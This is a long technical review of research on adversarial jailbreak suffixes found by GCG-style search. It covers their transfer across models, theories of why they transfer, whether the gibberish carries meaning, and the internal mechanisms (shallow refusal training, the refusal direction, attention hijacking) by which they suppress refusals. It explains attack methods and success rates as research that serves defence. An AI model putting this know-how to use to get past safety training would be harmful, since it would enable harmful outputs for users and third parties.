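The best-known figures, in the bottom row, count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked: the three short ones and the long one made by joining them. PaLM-2 produced eight sampled answers per suffix, so each request had up to 32 chances to succeed. A single short suffix succeeded on fewer than half of the requests on every model in the table. Zou and colleagues give somewhat different totals elsewhere in the paper, such as 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

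Claude 2's 2.1% is eight requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues think the Claude results may be partly due to a filter in the chat interface, which seemed to block some messages before they reached the model. They showed the companies their results before publication and expected these particular suffixes to stop working.

A longer search doesn't always give better transfer. During the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss fell steeply in the first half and slowly in the second. Success on the commercial models rose at first but began to fall in the second half. Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which the search keeps adapting the suffix to peculiarities of its source models that other models don't share. They chose the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, so an earlier version might have transferred better.

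### How reliable transfer is

Meade and colleagues tested whether these results hold more widely. They repeated the search on three of Zou and colleagues' combinations of source models, made three suffixes for each, and tried them on 13 open models. Llama-Guard, an automated judge, decided which answers were harmful. They measured how much adding the suffix raised the attack success rate, so a model that complied anyway didn't count as a success.

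Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5 was resistant. The average rise was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. These three had all gone through preference optimization, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and a related method called DPO.

Searching directly on such models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Suffixes optimized on the 13B model raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of the three suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimized on both models together, two produced no harmful answers from either.

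Meade and colleagues dispute that GCG reliably finds transferable suffixes. In their tests, most runs failed to produce a good suffix, and a suffix optimized on one set of source models failed on most other models. They write that they are not contradicting the earlier results, and they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. They also don't claim that no suffix transfers to preference-optimized models. They later gave the paper a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

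Much of the apparent conflict arises because Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, while Huang and colleagues reported the best of 50. Those 50 suffixes came from Llama-2 and included ones that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo. For security, the best result matters more than the average because an attacker can keep the best suffix and discard the rest. However, the attacker has to query the target to find out which suffix works on it.

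The strength of the search matters too. On Llama-3, ordinary GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests, but a modified version by Huang and colleagues succeeded on over 56%. Suffixes from the modified version also worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. A weak search may therefore explain at least some of the resistance that Meade and colleagues saw in preference-optimized models, as it had with ARCA and Vicuna.

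Still, transfer is patchy, and an explanation of it has to cover the failures as well as the successes.

### Training on another model's answers

Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT. (Distillation is training one model to imitate another.) Earlier research on images had shown that attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones.

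If suffixes transfer because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, those optimized on Vicuna should work best on ChatGPT and worse on other companies' models. The near-total failure on Claude 2 fits this prediction, as does the failure on Llama-2 and Gemma that Meade and colleagues report. The result on Google's PaLM-2 fits less well. The better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 31.7% of requests to PaLM-2, almost the same as the 34.3% on GPT-3.5, though the eight tries per request may have inflated the PaLM-2 figure.

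Zou and colleagues proposed making similar student models of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether attacks on Claude and GPT-4 improved. As a step in this direction, they report that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from their other source models. But this result is an average over a set of commercial models. If distillation explains the transfer, the gain should appear on Claude in particular, and the average can't show whether it did.

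In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a more direct experiment on three pairs of models from different families, such as Llama-3.1 8B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 7B as the student. They trained each student to reproduce its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's ability to refuse, they mixed in 5,120 refusals that it had generated before this training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

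After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both a fixed collection of jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes that Angell and colleagues made on the student. Imitating harmless answers was therefore enough to make the student more useful for developing attacks on its teacher.

This is the best evidence that distillation increases transfer, and it matches how Zou and colleagues used Vicuna to attack ChatGPT. A comparison in which the student imitates a third model would strengthen it by testing whether the gain depends on which model the student imitates. Distillation can't be the only cause of transfer, since suffixes also transfer to models that the source model never imitated.

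### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation that doesn't require one model to have copied another. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal in a picture looks. If the correct label *y* is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. They help identify ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can reverse them, and people generally can't see them.

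Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over such features. If the invisible features exist in the data, then two classifiers trained separately will probably both learn them, and a change that exploits them will fool both.

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For example, they took a picture of a dog, chose another label at random, "cat," and made a small adversarial change that caused a classifier to label the picture "cat." They gave it that label in the training set, although people would still see a dog. They altered the whole training set this way and trained a new classifier on it, which did well on normal pictures with correct labels. Only the adversarial changes connected the altered pictures to their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify real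 cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the opposite, building a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. An ordinary classifier trained on it was accurate and much harder to fool. That supports the idea that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method. However, it need not always come from the data, since they acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features.

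*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts this account but describes an experiment that complicates the part about people. In the experiment, people who had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image did well above chance on most images. People may therefore be able to pick up some of these patterns when asked to, even though they don't use them to decide what a picture shows.

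All of this evidence comes from images. For language models, the corresponding idea would be that some token combinations that look meaningless to a reader are correlated with compliant answers in ordinary text, so models trained on similar text would respond to them in similar ways. Suffixes transfer between models with different tokenizers, which fits this idea, because a suffix that depended on its source model's exact tokens should stop working when another model splits it differently.

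More direct evidence for text is limited. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) reports that features extracted from harmless datasets can work as adversarial suffixes, and argues that the suffixes produced by attacks also contain meaningful features. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) compares the model's representations of triggers and readable text. The triggers lay closest to the hateful text the search had targeted and to other sentences with a similar meaning. So the model may process the gibberish much as it would a readable sentence, though the paper calls transfer an open problem. Neither result is as strong as the experiment with the relabeled pictures. The equivalent for text would be to train a new model on the gibberish and find that it had learned something useful about normal language.

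Researchers have also found less transfer than shared features would predict. Suffixes don't transfer between the two Llama-2 chat models, although these should share more features than almost any other pair because they belong to the same family. Shared features are probably not enough for transfer. The 13B model resisted even the suffixes made for it, so a suffix could exploit a feature that both models have and still be too weak to overcome the larger model's refusal training.

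### Similar internal representations

Angell and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models rather than in the data. They reasoned that if two models represent the same inputs in similar ways, a flaw in one model's representation should also be present in the other's.

To measure similarity, they gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each prompt, they listed its 100 neighbors, the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of neighbors on both lists by the number on at least one. If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbors for every prompt, each prompt has 150 different neighbors in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on whether the models refuse the same things.

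Researchers measured transfer by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampling ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. Most of these jailbreaks were not optimized suffixes, so the results are only indirect evidence about suffixes.

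In the distillation experiment, imitating the teacher's harmless answers increased both similarity and transfer. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in every 100 to about 59. Distillation may therefore be one way models develop similar representations, and learning the same features from similar data may be another. Angell and colleagues connect their results to the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on similar representations of the world even when their designs and training data differ.

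A third study supports the connection with pretraining. *One Leak Away* (2025) built a predictor to identify which jailbreaks would transfer from Llama-2-7B-Chat to models fine-tuned from it. Using only the original model's representations, the predictor was right about 75% of the time on a fine-tuned model that had not been used to build it. The useful information was mostly in the deeper layers, from about the fifteenth onward.

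Suffixes can transfer between two models better in one direction than in the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked fairly well on Qwen, while suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama-3.2. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, so their main result couldn't show such a difference.

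This asymmetry is probably due to the strength of each model's refusals. Llama-3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix that works on it has to push the model further from refusal, which is more than enough for Qwen. A suffix from Qwen may push Llama-3.2 in the right direction but not far enough. In line with this, the size of the push away from refusal predicted which Llama-3.2 suffixes worked on Qwen, much as it had predicted success within Qwen. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama-3.2 to analyze transfer in that direction.

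Shared representations can also explain the failures that Meade and colleagues found. On this account, a suffix transfers only if the two models represent it similarly and it is strong enough to overcome the target's refusals. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B may well represent suffixes similarly but refuse too strongly for most GCG suffixes to work. If so, this account explains more of the results than the other two, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models develop similar representations. Distillation, common features in the data, or both could be the reason.

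### Why transfer matters

Suffixes found on Vicuna also made GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 comply, even though those models came from different companies and played no part in the search. With so many possible suffixes, an optimizer with access to every weight might well find one that exploits some quirk of one model's weights. A suffix that worked only on that model could reasonably be called an accident, but the three models are unlikely to share the same quirk by chance.

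However, the models were trained on overlapping collections of internet text and taught to refuse similar requests in similar ways, and some were trained on the answers of others, which is called distillation. Transfer is therefore evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't show which one. If the cause is mostly distillation, the flaw may be limited to ChatGPT and the models that imitate it, but if the cause is patterns in human writing that people don't respond to when they read, the flaw could affect any model that learns from human writing.

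## How meaningless the suffixes are

Whether suffixes exploit patterns that people ignore depends on what the suffixes contain. A string can be called gibberish because people can't read it, because it is improbable as text, or because it contains nothing a model can use. A string often has some of these properties but not others. Most English speakers can't read a sentence in Finnish, but it is ordinary text, and a model trained on many languages can respond to it. "Salary monthly Ruiz a receives $500" is improbable as text, but most people can work out what it means. A string of randomly chosen tokens is usually gibberish in all three senses.

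### Readable fragments in jailbreak suffixes

Zou and colleagues found that some of their suffixes were partly readable. One included an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it. This resembles the affirmative target, which began with "Sure" and then repeated the request. The search started from filler and its loss didn't reward readable text, so it probably kept these words because they made the target more probable.

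Another suffix contained words about restoring something into one sentence with correct grammar and a colon, which hints at an instruction but isn't a clear one. Other suffixes had even less structure. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable phrases appeared more often when the search used several requests and several models, but they didn't count them. If they're right, one reason may be that a real instruction affects every model trained on human text, whereas text that exploits a quirk of one model wouldn't work on the others.

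### Nonsense prompts that produce chosen sentences

*Talking Nonsense* used GCG to search for nonsense prompts that produce harmless sentences as well as harmful ones. It took 200 targets each from the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and AdvBench's harmful strings. As in the exact-string test, the user's message was just twenty optimized tokens. A prompt succeeded if the answer contained the target word for word.

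| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The harmful strings were the easiest targets for all four models. The four sets also differ in length and wording, so this doesn't show that harmfulness itself makes a string an easier target. But it fits the suspicion that refusal training has little effect when the prompt contains no readable harmful request.

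Short targets were much easier than long ones. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%, respectively. Allowing thirty prompt tokens instead of twenty raised Llama-2-7B's rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

Success also depended on how natural the target was. Sets of targets with lower average perplexity were easier to produce, although individual sentences showed no clear trend. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. The prompts therefore seem to steer a model toward sentences that are already fairly natural, without giving an attacker complete control over its output.

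As text, the prompts were about as improbable as random tokens. *Talking Nonsense* reports average log perplexities for Llama-2-7B of 11.7 for the nonsense prompts, 11.6 for random strings and 4.1 for natural prompts, or roughly 124,000, 105,000 and 60 as ordinary perplexities. Llama-2's perplexity on the nonsense prompts was therefore higher than the 32,000 it would have had if it had assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. Automated filters can often detect such strings because their perplexity is so high.

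But perplexity misses some of the order in the prompts. Conditional entropy, calculated here across all the prompts joined together, measures how uncertain the next token is once the previous one is known. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the nonsense prompts and 12.06 for natural ones, which puts the nonsense prompts about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural language.

Many prompts also contained words related to the target text or its source. On average, about two of the twenty tokens came from the target, though prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines included "news" or "title".

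Two examples show how much the prompts vary in what they reveal about the intended output. One was meant to produce a headline about a Manchester Airport building that stayed closed after a crack appeared in a wall at a gate. The prompt included "Airport building", "remain", "Wall", "Gate" and "Liverpool Gazette", along with fragments of code. A reader could guess the subject, though not the exact headline. After writing the headline, Llama-2 attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette. The other prompt was meant to produce "Let me know if you have questions". It consisted mostly of code symbols and words such as "sums", "Map" and "Years", which give a reader almost no clue. The model wrote nearly the intended sentence, then added that the code it had been given was difficult to understand.

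The prompts were also fragile. Deleting or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing all the punctuation broke 97%. A person who has worked out a garbled message can usually still follow it with one more word missing, so this fragility suggests the model isn't simply recovering a message as a person would. However, the test was strict and counted an answer as a failure if it differed from the target by one word.

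### Which tokens do the work

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, tested whether jailbreak suffixes need all of their tokens. They gave each token a weight between 0 and 1, multiplied its embedding by that weight, and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss of the target + λ × average weight

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. A token that does little to make the target more probable gets a lower weight, and the program deletes it if the weight falls far enough. If the deletion raises the loss, the program puts the token back.

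They tried this on 50 AdvBench requests and three models, Vicuna-7B and the two sizes of Llama-2. On average, the program removed 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes, or less than one token each, and 7.5% from 30-token suffixes, or about two each. In one case it cut a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, a difference within the margin of error. An answer counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, so these rates may include some answers that neither refused nor helped.

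Nearly every token therefore seems to contribute something. The tokens with the lowest weights tended to be punctuation and function words such as "the", while words with more meaning had higher weights. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Talking Nonsense* that nonsense prompts fail without their punctuation, but the tests were very different. *Talking Nonsense* removed all the punctuation from finished prompts that had to produce an exact sentence. Mu and colleagues removed a few tokens during the search, when the remaining tokens could still change to compensate, and the model only had to stop refusing.

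A token can affect a model's output without meaning anything to a reader. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model write a particular continuation, to learn what different tokens do. Most of their six models had been pretrained but not trained for chat, and the main results come from 208 prompts for one of them, Pythia-6.9B.

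They first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same, which removed about 20% of the tokens. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens acted as keywords, which only a few others could replace without changing the continuation. The replacements that worked were often related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens acted as fillers. Deleting a filler changed the continuation, but many unrelated tokens could replace it without doing so.

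The last token was the hardest to replace and usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt ended in "where" and the model continued with "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London." The last token of a jailbreak suffix probably can't lead into the answer in quite the same way, because the chat-template tokens come between them.

Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Rakotonirina and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds its response partly from the meanings of individual tokens, as it does with ordinary language. Although the grammar is nothing like that of ordinary language, shuffling the tokens almost always destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place.

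They applied the same tests to ordinary Wikipedia passages. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing what the model wrote next, and the remaining text often looked like a telegram. A pretrained model may therefore use only part of the text that makes a passage readable to a person. A search that rewards only the right continuation does not select for the rest.

### Gibberish versions of ordinary prompts

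Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that could replace an ordinary prompt. They sampled 100 answers to the original prompt from a model, then used GCG to find another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts with the KL divergence:

difference = average of [log *p*(answer | original) − log *p*(answer | twin)]

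The average is over answers to the original prompt, and a difference of zero means the model responds to both prompts in the same way. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the 100 answers and asked to guess the prompt.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a difference of 19.4, compared with 3.7 for the gibberish twin. A typical answer to the original was therefore about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess, but about 40 times less probable after the twin. The guess is good English but omits the number of ways. The twin contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

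Another twin, for a question about problems that using AI could cause, contains "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI". In between are most of the Russian word for "which" and the Danish and Norwegian word for "will". An English speaker could guess the subject from this apparent noise, and someone who knew several European languages could recover more of the question.

These readable words may partly come from the starting point. The search's prompts beat GPT-4's guesses only 54% of the time when it began with arbitrary tokens, but 92% of the time when it began with GPT-4's guess and altered it. The transfer tests used 100 twins made on Vicuna by altering GPT-4's guesses. GPT-4, as judge, gave its top rating to 75 of the answers from Gemini Pro, 62 of those from GPT-4 and 36 of those from Claude 3 Haiku. Words left over from the readable guesses could account for much of this transfer.

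The odd-looking tokens did affect the model's responses. When Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a marker for an unknown token, the responses generally changed more for the twins than for the original prompts. But Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements rather than one, and found that many individual tokens could be changed without any effect.

But a twin can work without foreign words and unusual symbols. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 tokens that didn't appear in a sample of English text, the search worked about as well with the remaining 17,000. Penalizing improbable prompts made the twins more readable but usually less accurate. So excluding strange tokens hurts the search less than discouraging strange combinations of tokens.

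### Sentences rewritten as gibberish

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether gibberish can carry information for a model, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and used a search like GCG to change the tokens. The search scored each string by the probability that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate it back into the original sentence. One of the resulting strings contains most of the words and all the numbers of an arithmetic problem about starfish, out of order and mixed with "algebra", "dinner" and pieces of code.

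They then asked models questions in plain English about these strings. One set of questions was about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The other set was 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
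| Shuffled, before the search | 54% | 27% |
| Gibberish, after the search | 80% | 54% |

The search made the strings much more useful to the models, even though it added tokens that would seem only to hinder a reader. Pretrained models could use the strings too, so this ability doesn't depend on chat training. Given eight worked examples in plain English, Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the gibberish arithmetic problems, compared with 87% of the originals.

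Duan and colleagues argue that models identify the relevant words and infer how they fit together. Deleting a token that came from the original sentence usually changed the model's final representation more than deleting an added one. The representation of the gibberish also became more like that of the original sentence as the model processed the words that followed, particularly those related to the question. A question about a salary, for example, helps the model connect "Ruiz", "monthly" and "$500".

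Models did worse on shortened versions of the arithmetic problems than on the gibberish, although the shortened versions look more readable. These versions kept only the most influential tokens, in their original order. But the shortened starfish problem is missing one of its three numbers, so a person couldn't solve it either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models can use gibberish better than readable text with the same information.

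In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as gibberish, each paired with its normal answer. These models did about as well as models trained on readable instructions, winning between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On a separate set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% after training on gibberish, 76.0% after training on readable instructions, and 63.1% with the instructions left blank.

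This resembles the experiment with the relabeled pictures of dogs and cats, but in those pictures everything that people could see pointed to the wrong label. The gibberish instructions still contain many of the original words, which point to the right answer. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their strings worked much less well when they excluded the original words from the search. The gibberish experiment therefore shows that models can learn from badly garbled text, but not that the text contains useful patterns that are meaningless to people.

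### Garbled instructions or meaningless features

These results support two explanations of how a suffix might work. The model may recover an instruction from garbled text, or it may respond to combinations of tokens that mean nothing to a reader.

The request for "Sure", the keywords and the foreign words all support the idea that the suffixes are garbled instructions. But most of this evidence comes from nonsense prompts that had to convey a subject, such as airports for a headline about an airport. A jailbreak suffix follows a readable request that already gives the subject, so it only has to stop the model from refusing, which it could do without containing any instruction.

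The transfer results also suggest that the suffixes do more than convey a garbled instruction. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a plain English instruction to start with "Sure, here's" worked much less often than the better suffix from Vicuna. If the suffixes worked only by conveying that instruction, the plain English version should have worked at least as well.

A garbled instruction can be more effective than a clear one, possibly because refusal training covers clear instructions better. A model might work out what the garbled instruction means without recognizing it as something to resist, much as some models answer harmful requests written in a cipher. This explanation applies only to suffixes that contain an instruction. Researchers could test it by rewriting the readable part of a suffix in plain English, or deleting only that part, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

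So far, there is stronger evidence that models can recover meaning from garbled text than that jailbreak suffixes work mainly through such meaning. A suffix can also work partly through meaning and partly without it. A few words may suggest how the answer should begin, while other tokens weaken the refusal in a way no reader could see.

### What a person could follow

None of these studies gave the strings to people who didn't already know what they produced. *Evil twins are not that evil* comes closest, with a test in which its four authors labeled 1,971 tokens from their prompts as important or unimportant. Their judgments matched the model's behavior fairly well. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 working replacements, while unimportant ones had a median of 15 according to the main text and 35 according to the appendix. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed about 63% of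 the time.

However, they were experts on these prompts and could see each prompt's continuation as they labeled it. It is much easier to see why "Greece" matters once you know that the next words are about the Greek Orthodox Church. Their test shows that people can partly explain a prompt after seeing its effect, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted that effect. A better test would have people read a string and choose its effect from several options, as researchers did with adversarial images.

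Without such a test, the examples are the best guide. A person could probably work out much of a sentence that Duan and colleagues rewrote, because most of its words are still there. They could guess the subject of the airport prompt but not the exact headline. If a jailbreak suffix contains a request to repeat a sentence and add "Sure", a reader could understand the request but not the tokens around it. A reader couldn't make sense of a string of code symbols and unrelated words, even when it reliably changes what a model does. Nobody seems to have counted how many working jailbreak suffixes are strings like this.

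## What the suffix does inside the model

Researchers who have the model's weights can trace how even an unreadable suffix works, because they can inspect and alter every step between the prompt and the first word of the answer.

### How information moves between tokens

The models in these studies are transformers, like most current chat models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. The list starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds something to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives those tokens its own scores between 0 and 1, transforms their lists, and adds them up in proportion to the scores. The layer also has a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute the probabilities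 for the next token.

Only attention carries information between tokens, so a suffix can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix can't change how the model represents the request before it. The activations at the word "bomb", for example, are the same with or without the suffix. The suffix can only change how much information from the request reaches the tokens that follow.

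### Refusal training mainly changes the first words

GCG optimizes the suffix to produce only the first few words of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace this to refusal training. They gave 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Llama-2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

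Starting an answer with a refusal is enough to make even a pretrained model look safe. The pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When they had to begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. People who write those words rarely go on to do what they were asked, and the models had learned this pattern before any refusal training. Developers can therefore get a model to refuse by changing little more than how its answers start.

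To see whether refusal training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers and compared the chat model with the pretrained model at each token:

difference at token *k* = KL divergence between the two models' predictions, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, which an attacker can exploit. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one, multiplied by the probability that it continues. To use invented numbers, suppose refusal training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer drops from 45% to about 0.1%, but a suffix that raises the first probability back to 0.5 returns the total to 45%.

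Qi and colleagues think training has little effect beyond the opening of an answer because almost none of it covers what comes later. People who write example answers have no reason to write half of a bomb recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a half-finished harmful answer for them to penalize.

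To test this, they wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on them. They also included harmless requests in the training to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
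| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After the extra training, attacks that supply the opening directly almost always failed, but GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. If a suffix only made the opening words probable, GCG's success rate should have fallen about as far. Shallow refusal training therefore explains a large part of the attack but probably not all of it.

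These models were from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It reports a training method that spreads the difference over a passage in which the model assesses the request before answering or refusing.

### One direction that controls refusal

The choice between "Sure" and "I cannot" depends heavily on the refusal direction, and Ball and colleagues measured how much each suffix pushed the model along it. They took the direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which describes such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer for every template token after the request, then kept the one that gave them the most control over refusals.

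Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed this one direction from the running lists at every layer and token, the models refused far less often and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

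Arditi and colleagues examined a single adversarial suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last template token, the activations for the plain requests aligned strongly with the refusal direction. The random suffix hardly changed this, so strange text after a request is not enough to suppress refusal. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

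The researchers then identified the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. On a plain request, these heads attended mainly to the request. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention to its own tokens, and they then added much less to the refusal direction.

One suffix on one small model might be a special case. That now seems unlikely, because the push away from refusal also predicted success in the much larger collection of suffixes that Ball and colleagues made on four models. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found the loss of attention on four other models with seven to nine billion weights. For every attention head, they computed:

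attention rate = attention to the request with the suffix ÷ attention to the request alone

On Gemma2-9B, the median rate was about 0.8 when the search began and about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can account for the initial drop to 0.8 but not for the further drop. However, a loss of attention to the request is not unique to gibberish. Hu and colleagues also saw it in jailbreaks that wrap the request in a refined prompt template and in those that put a series of example conversations before the request.

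### Where the decision forms

Arditi and colleagues measured refusal at the chat-template tokens, which are identical in every conversation. Other experiments suggest that refusals depend on these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed them after harmful requests from AdvBench. Refusals fell from 100% to 85% on Llama-2-7B, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2-7B, and from 96% to 59% on Llama-3-8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that introduce the model's turn and inserted them again in the middle of an answer, which triggered stronger refusals than the prompt alone. It describes these tokens as places where evidence of harm accumulates. This is possible even though the tokens never change, because attention carries information to them from earlier text.

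Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether suffixes act through the same tokens. They took 1,200 suffixes from 300 GCG runs on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. Each run used a single request, and some of the suffixes came from partway through the search. They tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, nearly 900,000 prompts in all, and an automated judge scored the answers. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. This range let them compare weak and strong suffixes from the same search method.

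They began with a knockout experiment on 1,000 successful jailbreaks. In each run, they prevented one group of later tokens from attending to the suffix at every layer, without changing the rest of the computation. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the template tokens, even though the model could still attend to the suffix while writing its answer. It failed only occasionally when they blocked the opening words of the answer instead.

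The suffix seems to affect what happens after the answer's opening, as the results of the deeper refusal training also suggest. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether blocking the suffix's influence on the template tokens stops attacks only by keeping the model from saying "Sure". They wrote an affirmative opening into the answer and repeated the knockout, which still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. In a separate test, answers with a supplied opening were more often harmful when a GCG suffix followed the request than when a row of exclamation marks did.

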